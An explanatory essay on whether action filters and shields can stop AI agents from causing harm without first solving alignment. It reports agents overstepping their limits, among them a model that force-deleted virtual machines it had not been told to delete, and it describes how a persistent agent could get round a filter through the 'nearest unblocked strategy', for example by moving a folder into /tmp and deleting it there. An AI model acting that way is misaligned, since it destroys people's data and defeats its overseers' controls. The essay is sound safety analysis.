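# Whether an action filter for AI agents can block harm without first solving alignment

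## What an action filter is and what it has to know

An action filter is a component that inspects each step an AI agent proposes to take and either allows or blocks it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or using websites. The filter is separate from the agent and can work without access to the agent's reasons for its steps. The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want, and to keep doing so when nobody is checking. Current methods solve it only in part. Filters are appealing mainly because they seem to offer a way around this problem, by blocking harmful steps whatever the agent is pursuing.

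### From proposal to execution

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs an answer from a person. For example, an agent that files receipts after a business trip transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may propose to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again. A filter has to be ready for that step even though nobody specified it beforehand.

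A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the details to use it with, such as the delete command and a folder, or the email program and a recipient. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out. The filter runs after the model writes the request and before the software executes it.

Action filters differ in what information they receive and in what happens after they block an action. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is a language model. It receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete details of the proposed tool call and some notes on the tool's effects, but none of the agent's reasoning. A block ends the run, and an error or timeout in the guard counts as a block. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents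 that operate a computer's interface, the filter receives the instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. When it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation so that the agent can propose a different one from the same point. Filters of this general kind are already in everyday use in Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

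### Action rules and outcome rules

A filter needs a rule to enforce. An action rule forbids a kind of action that the filter can recognise from the action itself, such as making a payment or emailing an outside address. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example `rm "/tmp/.*"`, a pattern that confines the delete command to the folder for temporary files. A simple program can enforce this rule by comparing characters, without information about what the files contain or who wants them.

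An outcome rule forbids actions because of their effects, such as losing someone's data. Applying one requires predicting what the action will do, and comparing characters is not enough for that.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on an office server, and the agent proposes `rm -rf /srv/projects/2019`, which deletes that folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. The same command can be harmless or harmful, depending on facts that don't appear in it. If last night's backup holds a copy and nobody uses the folder, the deletion is harmless and does what the user wanted. If there is no backup, the firm loses a year of records. If a billing program reads a price list from the folder once a month, the next invoice run fails, possibly weeks later, and someone has to trace the fault even if there is a backup. If the firm's lawyers have placed the files under a legal hold,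 an instruction to preserve records that may be evidence in a lawsuit, the deletion may be unlawful even if no one at the firm would ever have opened them again.

An action rule against deleting anything outside `/tmp` blocks all of these, including the harmless one, and the disk stays full. A rule that permits deletions under `/srv` allows them all. Action rules also miss some deletions, since an agent can empty a folder without the delete command by overwriting the files or writing a short script that removes them. For this reason, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter instructed to judge an action's real-world impact rather than the surface text of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the filter evaluates the script. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent began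 deleting branches on the shared server. The filter would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Fixed rules can block useful work and still miss harm, as Tsai and Bagdasarian found when they tested an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent attempted 20 file and email tasks on a Linux machine and completed 14 on average with no rules. Under a rule against every action that changes anything, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. Under a rule against deletion only, it completed 12.2, but nothing stopped it from obeying a planted email that told it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Tsai and Bagdasarian then had a language model write a new set of action rules for each task. With those rules, the agent completed 12 tasks and refused to forward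 the messages except where the user had asked it to do what urgent emails requested. The test was small, with made-up tasks and a model now long out of date, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact figures. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that the rules can be no better than the model's grasp of the user's preferences, of social norms and of what the task requires. A filter can enforce such rules mechanically, but a person or a model must first use judgement to write them.

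Agents have made the disk-space mistake on real machines. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a helper agent got the value of `$HOME`, a variable that normally stands for the user's personal folder, wrong and ran the delete command on the real folder. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, explained in a post reprinted by the blogger Willison (2026) that such deletions happen when the model tries to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder and deletes the original by mistake. He said this happens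 most often when users have switched off the protections. One of those protections is a review step that exists to block such actions, as Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* notes.

A simple action rule, "never delete a home directory", would have saved Shumer's files, but it would not have helped in a case from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A user told the model to delete three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a remote server. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking and force-deleted their working folders. Unsaved work on one of them may also have been lost. A ban on deleting things on virtual machines would have blocked the task the user requested. The deletions were harmful because of which machines these were and what was on them. OpenAI reports that such behaviour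 is rare in absolute terms but more common than in the previous model.

The virtual machines case also depends on authorisation, meaning what the user or owner has actually permitted, which the command itself does not show. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) bases its definition of security on authorisation. An action is secure relative to a context if the agent's overall objective is approved, the action serves the current task, the instructions come from a trusted source, and information stays within its permitted bounds. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a request to delete the file with ID 13, which passes all four tests in one context but is an attack in another, where the source lacks authority and nobody has approved the objective. Authorisation does not settle whether an action is harmful, though. A user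 can sincerely authorise a deletion that wrecks the billing run, and a filter that checks only permission will let it through. An agent can also delete, without permission, a file that no one will ever miss.

### The threshold rule and its errors

Since a filter can seldom be certain what an action will do, it has to work with a probability. Write *a* for the proposed action, *s* for the state of the world in which the agent would take it, and P(harm | *s*, *a*) for the estimated probability that harm follows. The basic decision rule is then:

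block *a* in state *s* if P(harm | *s*, *a*) > τ

Someone chooses the threshold τ beforehand. One way to choose it is to compare the expected losses from allowing and blocking an action. Let P be the probability above, H the loss from the harm, and B the loss from blocking a harmless action. The expected loss is P × H from allowing the action and (1 − P) × B from blocking it, so blocking has the smaller expected loss whenever P is greater than B / (B + H). If a wrongful block takes five minutes of the user's time, and losing the folder destroys forty hours of work, τ is 5 / 2,405, or about 0.2%.

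An action rule is the special case in which the decision depends on *a* alone. For an outcome rule, most of the difficulty is in determining *s*, the state of the world. A filter receives only a request, a log of earlier steps and perhaps a screenshot, and has to infer the rest. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance that the folder on the office server has no backup, a 10% chance that another program reads the folder, and a 1% chance that the folder is under a legal hold. If the three are independent and, for simplicity, equally harmful, the probability that at least one of them holds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 15%, and the filter blocks the action.

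If the filter can look things up, it can open the backup log and find a copy, which lowers the estimate to 11%. It can then search the scheduled jobs and find none that reads the folder, which leaves the 1% for the legal hold. That is still five times the threshold, and the missing fact is probably in a lawyer's inbox and not on the server. So the filter must either find out about legal holds or block nearly every deletion of old business records. The estimates must also be precise. With τ at 0.2%, a filter is not much use if it cannot distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a hundred.

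A filter that works from estimates will make two kinds of error. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A filter with a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1% would block 19 of the harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Because harmful actions are rare, only about one block in six would prevent any harm, even though both error rates sound low. If only 2 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the filter would still block about 100 harmless ones.

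False alarms also add up over a long job. An agent that takes 50 harmless steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, has about a 40% chance of being blocked at least once. Raising τ makes these interruptions rarer but lets more harmful actions through. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better estimates, which means having more of the relevant facts or drawing better conclusions from them. The number of misses also doesn't show how severe they are, since the one action in 10,000 that gets through may delete a scratch file or the firm's only customer database.

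### Closed and open environments

How hard it is to estimate P(harm | *s*, *a*) depends on the agent's environment. In a closed environment, such as a board game, engineers can list in advance the possible states, the other actors and the effects of every action. A robot arm alone in a cage comes close. In such settings, engineers can compute a filter, called a shield, from a formal model of the environment. The shield's guarantee holds to the extent that the model is accurate.

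An open environment is one whose states, other actors and possible effects nobody can list in advance. The office server is open in this sense because colleagues save files to it while the agent works, programs that no one remembers installing depend on its folders, and a letter from a court can change which deletions are lawful. Anthropic points out that moving the same agent from a corporate laptop to a personal phone changes the data it can reach and what is at stake. Tsai and Bagdasarian attribute the failures of hand-written rules to this openness. Rule writers cannot account for every context, so their rules are too strict in some places and too lax in others, and the problem gets worse as one agent takes on more kinds of task.

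### The First Law

The idea of forbidding harm as such goes back to science fiction. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround", forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The law is a pure outcome rule because it forbids a result without naming any actions. No filter can enforce the law's second half, since a filter can stop an action but cannot make the agent take one. For example, if a filter keeps blocking deletions, the disk may fill up and bring the server down.

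In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) applied Asimov's question to software agents and asked how to formalise harm and have an agent avoid it with a reasonable amount of computation. One of their opening scenarios is an early version of the case above. A software robot is told to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape.

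Their main device was a constraint with the name `dont-disturb`. It takes a condition C, for instance "this file is on tape or it still exists", and requires that wherever C was true at the start, it stays true after every action in the plan. In symbols, with W₀ for the initial description of the world, W_j for the description after the j-th action, and θ for any choice of particular objects, such as one file:

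if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_j ⊨ Cθ for every j

The agent is thus responsible only for new damage, and not for files that were already missing. Before it adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. Deleting `paper.tex` removes the file, which violates the constraint unless a copy is on tape, so the agent must drop the deletion or archive the file first. The constraint overrides the user's orders. A weaker constraint, `restore`, requires the agent to tidy up after itself unless that conflicts with the user's orders. These constraints are outcome rules, and checking them takes little compute, because the time for each comparison grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni had considered a more ambitious approach, in which the agent must prove in a general logic that an action is harmless before taking it,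 but set it aside as computationally intractable.

The check takes little computation because of what Weld and Etzioni assumed. Their agent starts with complete and correct information, nothing else changes its world, every effect is fully predictable, and the description of each action lists everything the action alters. Someone also has to write the constraints, and the one about tape backups doesn't cover billing programs or legal holds. Weld and Etzioni said their constraints captured only some aspects of harm, and they wondered whether constraints were the right way to represent it. They considered the most important open question to be how to do without a static world and complete information.

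To enforce a rule against harm on an agent with a command line and an internet connection, a filter needs broad knowledge of how computers, firms, laws and people behave, and a standard for which results count as harm. A system with that much knowledge and judgement starts to resemble the agent it is supposed to restrain, which raises the question of why it deserves more trust. Building a reliable filter against harm may therefore require solving much of the alignment problem that its designers hoped to avoid.

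## How shields work when the environment can be modelled

Weld and Etzioni could check a plan with little computation because only their software robot's own actions could change its world. Shields don't need that assumption, because the formal model behind a shield covers what the environment may do as well as what the agent does. If the model is accurate, engineers can prove that the agent will never break the safety rule, whatever goes on inside the agent. Shields are therefore the best case for blocking harm without first solving alignment, but somebody has to supply the model.

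### From a water tank to a list of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program normally finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it. The paper's running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Once a second, the program sets an inlet valve to open or closed, trying to keep the heater's energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

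Building a shield starts with an abstract model of the environment that leaves out everything irrelevant to safety. For the tank, the model contains the water level and limits on the flow, but not the heater. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, none flow in while it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The model does not need exact flows or probabilities, but it must be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real tank can do. It may also allow for things that never happen.

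Next comes the specification, a formal statement of what is unacceptable. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The tank's specification includes these lines, and a fourth that swaps "open" and "close" in the last one:

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

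Software turns these formulas into a safety automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads each event. If the events break the rule, the automaton enters an error state. This works only for rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. "The tank never overflows" is such a rule, but "the agent eventually finishes its task" is not, because at any moment the agent might still finish later.

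The model and the automaton together define a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks the next observation from those the model allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. For the water tank, this game has 602 states. Treating the water as an opponent means that the guarantee covers the worst possible sequence of flows.

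A program then solves the game. It starts from all the states that do not already break the rule, and removes every state from which the environment could force the agent out of the remaining set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The states that survive form the winning region W, from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game inside W:

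allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

Here g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation, and δ gives the state that follows when the agent takes action a.

The tank's shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres flow in each second while none flow out. From 93 litres the level can therefore reach 99, which the rule permits, but from 94 it can reach 100. At the bottom of the tank, the level can fall by 3 litres before a closed valve may open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Opening the valve at 94 litres usually wouldn't cause an overflow, but the shield blocks it because the model allows a sequence of events that would. This is equivalent to setting τ to zero in the threshold rule.

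Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent keeps to the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Computing the shields took two seconds or less for the tank, two small grid worlds and a simulated car. The car, which was controlled by a neural network, never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing into walls at the end of training. A simple filter can restrain an agent that nobody understands, because the work of computing a shield depends on the size of the model and the rule, not on how complicated the agent is.

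### Offering safe actions and overriding unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, and the agent chooses from the list. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. This kind of shield also works on an agent that will not be trained further, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then picks the first safe one.

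Like a post-posed shield, a filter for a language-model agent checks each action after the agent chooses it, but it usually refuses an action without substituting another. Refusal would not be enough for the tank. With the valve closed and 1 litre left, the valve must be opened, because leaving it closed breaks the rule. A shield can enforce this because the agent has only two actions and the model predicts the effect of each. The second half of Asimov's First Law, the ban on harm through inaction, is therefore enforceable in this small environment. An agent with a command line has no such short list of actions from which to choose a safe replacement.

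A shield restricts what an agent does but doesn't make it behave better without the shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, some with shields and some without. In most experiments, the agents trained with a shield played less safely after training than those trained without one. A shielded agent doesn't experience the consequences of unsafe moves, because the shield blocks them. Penalising the agent for every blocked move did not reliably fix this. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

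### Risk instead of worst cases

A worst-case shield is often too strict when other actors are present. In a factory with several robots, another robot could drive into the agent's path at any time, so the only safe action might be to stay parked. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that use probabilities instead. These shields model the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after every action. This is a simple world model, the general term for anything that predicts the next state from a given state and action.

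Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action a in a state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and r(s′) is the lowest accident probability the agent can achieve from s′ onwards. The formula therefore assumes that after this one action the agent always makes the safest available choice. An agent that takes as much risk as the shield allows at every step will run a larger total risk than any single calculation shows.

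The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. A fixed threshold can rule out every action in a bad situation, and Pranger and Könighofer's shield then falls back on the least risky one. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one. Their shield allows an action if

δ × risk(action) ≤ risk(safest action)

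where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. If the safest option carries a 2% risk, the shield allows anything up to 4%. If the safest carries 30%, it allows up to 60%. There is always something the agent may do, but the rule puts no ceiling on the risk itself.

Calculating all these risks in advance takes a long time, because each moving part multiplies the number of states. In a setting much like the Snake game, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a shield that looked ten steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield online, during play, and only for states that the snakes could reach soon. While the agent's snake is still travelling down one corridor, the shield calculates the probability of a collision in each corridor it could take next. When the shield looked 15 steps ahead, the agent never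 lost to a collision and won about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% without a shield.

The horizon can't grow much further because the computing time rose exponentially. Every calculation up to 17 steps finished within a second, but close to 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds. Looking further ahead doesn't always help either. Over an unlimited future, the probability of an accident is often 100% for every action, so comparing probabilities no longer separates good actions from bad. But with a short horizon, the agent can reach a state where every option is dangerous, because the danger lay one step beyond the calculation. If an agent deletes a folder that a billing program reads once a month, the damage comes weeks later, far beyond any horizon of this kind.

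### When the probabilities are wrong

Errors in the model also accumulate over the horizon, which is another reason Könighofer and colleagues give for keeping it short. Suppose the modelled risk of an accident is 2% per step and the true risk is 8%. If the steps are independent, the risk over n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk per step. Over ten steps, the modelled risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, while the true risk is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A shield that tolerates a 20% risk over ten steps would let the agent go ahead, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

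Comparing each action with the safest one gives some protection against errors in the model. If the model understates every risk by the same factor, the ratio between any two risks stays the same, so the shield makes the same decisions. But errors are rarely so even, because engineers usually have plenty of data on common actions and little on rare ones. If the model estimates a 2% risk for one action and 3% for another, but the true risks are 8% and 3%, the shield will treat the more dangerous action as the safer one.

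*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by replacing each exact probability with a set of possible values. Its guarantee holds for every value in the set. If the set for the example runs from 1% to 8%, the shield has to plan for 8%, so it blocks more actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) relies more on human experts, who use a proof assistant to show that a controller is safe for a family of models with unknown parameters. The method also handles noisy observations. With both methods, someone still has to decide what the model covers, and an interval around a risk doesn't protect against a hazard that nobody included.

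Building the model is also the main practical obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer wrote software that computes a shield and attaches it to a standard learning program in a few lines of code. For small grid games, the software also generates the model. In one game, slippery tiles could send the agent into lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept violations low, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training, even though it learned to reach the goal reasonably well. Outside such games, users have to write the model themselves, which Pranger and Könighofer call a formidable challenge. The software also stores every state separately, so it works only for small state spaces.

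### Simulating each action before taking it

A robot can also estimate consequences by running simulations as it goes, instead of calculating them for every state in advance. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulator containing the robot, its surroundings and anyone else in them. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible next actions, each for ten seconds ahead, and rated the danger of the outcomes. In their example ratings, falling into a hole scores 10, a slow collision scores 4 and a safe outcome scores 0. On Robohub, a robotics news site, Winfield describes the engine as a governor that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and inhibits bad actions.

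The robot chose the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person, even at some risk to itself. If the person was equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose an action that was safe for itself. For example, it could block the path of someone about to fall into a hole, because bumping into the robot would be less dangerous than falling.

Winfield and colleagues tested this in an arena of about two metres by two, with a virtual hole and other robots standing in for people. On its own, the robot steered round the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot intercepted and saved it in every run. In the third trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole at about the same time. According to Winfield's blog post with the same title (2014), the robot saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

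In those 14 failures, the robot had time to save one of the two "people". It set off towards one, turned towards the other when the simulation showed danger there too, and reached neither. The predictions were accurate enough, but even with just three robots and one hole, the robot also needed a way to choose whom to help first. Its rule did not provide one, and the engine started afresh every half second. Winfield's team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it.

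The test conditions also made the simulator's task easier. A motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the programmers had entered the layout of the arena by hand. Winfield and colleagues note that the robot therefore could not respond to changes in its environment. If someone had moved the hole, the engine would have kept simulating it in its old position.

### Learning the model from experience

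Several groups have tried to build shields without a hand-written model. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start with no knowledge of the environment. While the agent explores, a second program records each sequence of actions and results. It merges sequences that appear to lead to the same situation, if the behaviour that follows them is identical for long enough. The program then computes a shield from the resulting compact model in the usual way, and updates both as new records come in. Merging allows the shield to block an action that the agent has never tried in a particular situation, if the action led to trouble in a similar one.

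An ordinary shield would block every untried action because the model contains no safe result for it, so the agent could never explore. Waga and colleagues therefore count untried actions as safe until there is recorded evidence that they are unsafe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method learns transition probabilities during training, reports a similar effect from optimistic estimates, under which almost all actions count as safe at the start.

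This makes accidents part of the method. In a simulated car race, the dynamic shield cut the number of bad training episodes by about 77%. In a five-by-five grid where the agent had to avoid the walls and another robot, the average number of bad episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The guarantee holds only in the limit, after the agent has tried every action the shield allows, in episodes long enough to reach every state. It also assumes that the same moves by agent and environment always have the same result, and Waga and colleagues removed other randomness from their test environments to make this true. Collisions in a simulator use only computing time, but people in an office will not accept losing even a few dozen folders while a shield learns which deletions are harmful.

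*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; called Pro2Guard in earlier versions) applies the idea to language-model agents. The system learns from traces, which are records of an agent's past runs. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no statements that matter for the rule, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each moment in a trace then becomes a list of yes-or-no answers, and each distinct list is a state.

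The system counts how often the agent went from one state to another. In the kitchen example, the agent went from the kitchen with the stove off to the kitchen with the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. The system adds one to the count for every step that the experts consider possible, so that it doesn't treat a step as impossible merely because no trace contains it. If a state occurs 30 times and could lead to four others, a step that never happened gets a probability of 1 in 34, or about 3%. During a run, the system looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If this falls below a threshold θ, the system either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

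Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date:

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest setting, the system prevented most of the harm but also most of the work. The warning balanced safety and useful work better, but it is only text in the prompt, which the agent can ignore. It may be enough for a careless agent, but it offers no protection against one that intends harm, which is the case where a filter would have to substitute for alignment.

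The same method also monitored a simulated self-driving car. With θ at 0.3, it warned before every violation and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest would leave a driver no time to react. The false positive rate rose to 75% with θ at 0.5 and to 100% at 0.7.

Given enough traces, ProbGuard can come with a statistical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ten percentage points of the true one. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces each, and that the driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 for a weaker version of the guarantee. They used 30 in each case, and say they were testing whether the warnings were useful, not trying to certify the models. Even with enough traces, a margin of ten percentage points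 is fifty times the 0.2% threshold from the folder-deletion example, and would be far too coarse to tell an acceptable deletion from an unacceptable one.

The model also contains states but no actions, so it gives the probability of harm from the current state, averaged over whatever the agent has tended to do next. Two actions proposed in the same state, one harmless and one disastrous, get the same score unless one of the yes-or-no statements distinguishes them. Since the counts describe one agent's habits, a new version with different habits would need new traces.

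### Which assumption fails first

Suppose an engineer wants a shield for an agent that clears disk space on an office server. For each folder, a model of the server could record whether a backup exists, whether another program reads the folder and whether it is under a legal hold. These three facts give one folder eight possible states, and 20 folders have 8²⁰, more than a billion billion. The engineer could avoid this growth by treating each folder separately, provided that no program depends on two of them at once.

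Missing possibilities are a bigger problem than size. Suppose one of the folders also synchronises with a client's computer, so that deleting it deletes the client's copy as well. None of the eight states represents this, so the model fails to allow for everything the real environment can do, even before anyone estimates a probability. In an open environment, this is generally the first assumption to fail. Wider intervals and more traces improve the probabilities attached to transitions in the model, but they don't add missing transitions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers estimation errors but not a poor choice of yes-or-no statements.

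A shield can fail badly when the environment departs from its model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the agent wins automatically as soon as an observation contradicts the model, because the guarantee covers only environments that fit it. From then on, their shield allows every action. An engineer could have the system halt instead, but only if the shield observes the contradiction, and it would not observe the loss of a file on a client's computer.

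Dynamic shielding is a partial exception, since it builds its own states from what it observes. The first assumption to fail there is that the agent can safely try things out. The shield would classify the deletion as safe until a client had lost the files, and it would learn from the loss only if somebody reported it as a violation.

One improvement is to write the assumptions down where people can inspect them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does this for agents that call tools. Its contracts list assumptions about the environment separately from what the agent must guarantee. If something goes wrong, an engineer can tell whether an assumption was false or the agent broke a rule. But the contracts can include only conditions that software can check, so they can't cover a legal hold that exists only as a letter in a lawyer's inbox.

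The alternative to listing the facts by hand is to use a much broader world model. This could be a language model that predicts what a command will do, or the more rigorous model that supporters of the Guaranteed Safe AI programme hope to build. A shield computed from such a model could account for synchronised folders and legal holds. But its proof would still hold only as far as the model is accurate. An engineer can check the tank's model by measuring two flow rates but has no comparable way to check a model of offices, clients and courts.

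## The argument that reliable filtering presupposes alignment

The argument that reliable filtering presupposes alignment starts from the filter's need for a broad world model and adds an agent that looks for gaps. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. A filter that enforces a rule against harm blocks only the harm it foresees.
2. In an open environment, harm can come by routes that nobody has listed, so foreseeing it takes general knowledge of the world.
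3. To classify a foreseen outcome as harmful, the filter also needs a standard of harm, and no short standard covers every case.
4. An agent that searches hard for ways to finish its task will find the harmful routes that the filter overlooks.
5. A predictor good enough to stop such an agent is itself a powerful AI, and people have to be able to trust its reports.

If all five hold, anyone who can build a reliable filter can already build a powerful AI that recognises harm and reports it truthfully, which is much of what alignment requires.

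Premise 2 is the least controversial. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how agents fail and what developers can do about it, says that rules enforced at run time provide strong guarantees. It also says that the main challenge for these rules is anticipating every unsafe class of action in an open-ended environment.

### Why short rules against harm have gaps

The best-known case for premise 3 is a thought experiment in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the alignment problem, imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner, who uses a wheelchair, sets the pump to increase the mother's distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the owner forbids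 explosions, she instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

The pump also has a regret button and avoids any future in which the owner presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the owner before they can reach the button. A filter that counted an action as harmful only if somebody complained would likewise miss harms that prevent anyone from complaining.

Each patch forbids one bad result that someone has already thought of. But the owner wants the mother alive, unburned and free of trauma. The owner would also prefer that the family dog survive, but would accept its death to save her. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

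In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky rejected the reading of his essay as a claim that advanced AI would be unable to understand human values. The essay is about how much an AI's goals must include, regardless of what it can predict. This distinction between goals and predictions matters for filters because a model might supply a standard of harm by predicting what people would object to, without having goals of its own.

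Writing a standard for a filter is also easier than writing a wish for the pump. The pump searches every possible future for the one that best fits the wish, so it will exploit any gap in the wording. A filter judges one proposed action at a time, and a gap in its standard causes harm only if the agent proposes a harmful action that the standard misses. For an agent that clears disk space by ordinary methods, a standard that covers lost data, broken programs and legal holds might be enough. An agent that searches harder for ways to do its task needs a more complete standard.

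### What a searching agent does when a filter blocks it

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, predicts that an agent whose best plan is forbidden will tend to choose the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. In the page's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it considers inventing a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and later to advertise the drug. Each patch seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find the next option.

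According to Arbital, an AI agent can be expected to replace a forbidden plan with a similar one under three conditions. First, the agent must be searching for plans, so that the search that produced the forbidden plan can also produce a similar one. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans, unlike tic-tac-toe, where someone could. Third, the AI must lack an exact criterion for what people value, unlike a chess program, which has rules that define a win.

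The page discusses penalties written into an agent's own goal, but an agent can get around an external filter in the same way. Suppose the filter on the office server forbids deletions outside `/tmp`, so the agent can't delete `/srv/projects/2019` directly. A persistent agent, even one with no ill will, could move the folder into `/tmp` and delete it there. Each step complies with the rule, but together they delete the records.

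A filter's error rate also matters more when the agent persists. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful actions, and the agent answers each block with another harmful variant. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of n variants gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% for 14 variants and 90% for 45. Real misses are not independent. A filter that has identified why the deletion is harmful may block every variant, while an agent that learns from each refusal will get through more often than it would if misses were independent. Explaining each block, as the filter in OSGuard does, helps a well-meaning agent find a safe alternative, but it also helps an agent that is looking for a way past the filter. Ending the run at the first block prevents repeated attempts but leaves more tasks unfinished.

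Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, a filter's scores on a fixed collection of actions may not predict how it will perform in use. A developer would have to run the agent and the filter together to find out.

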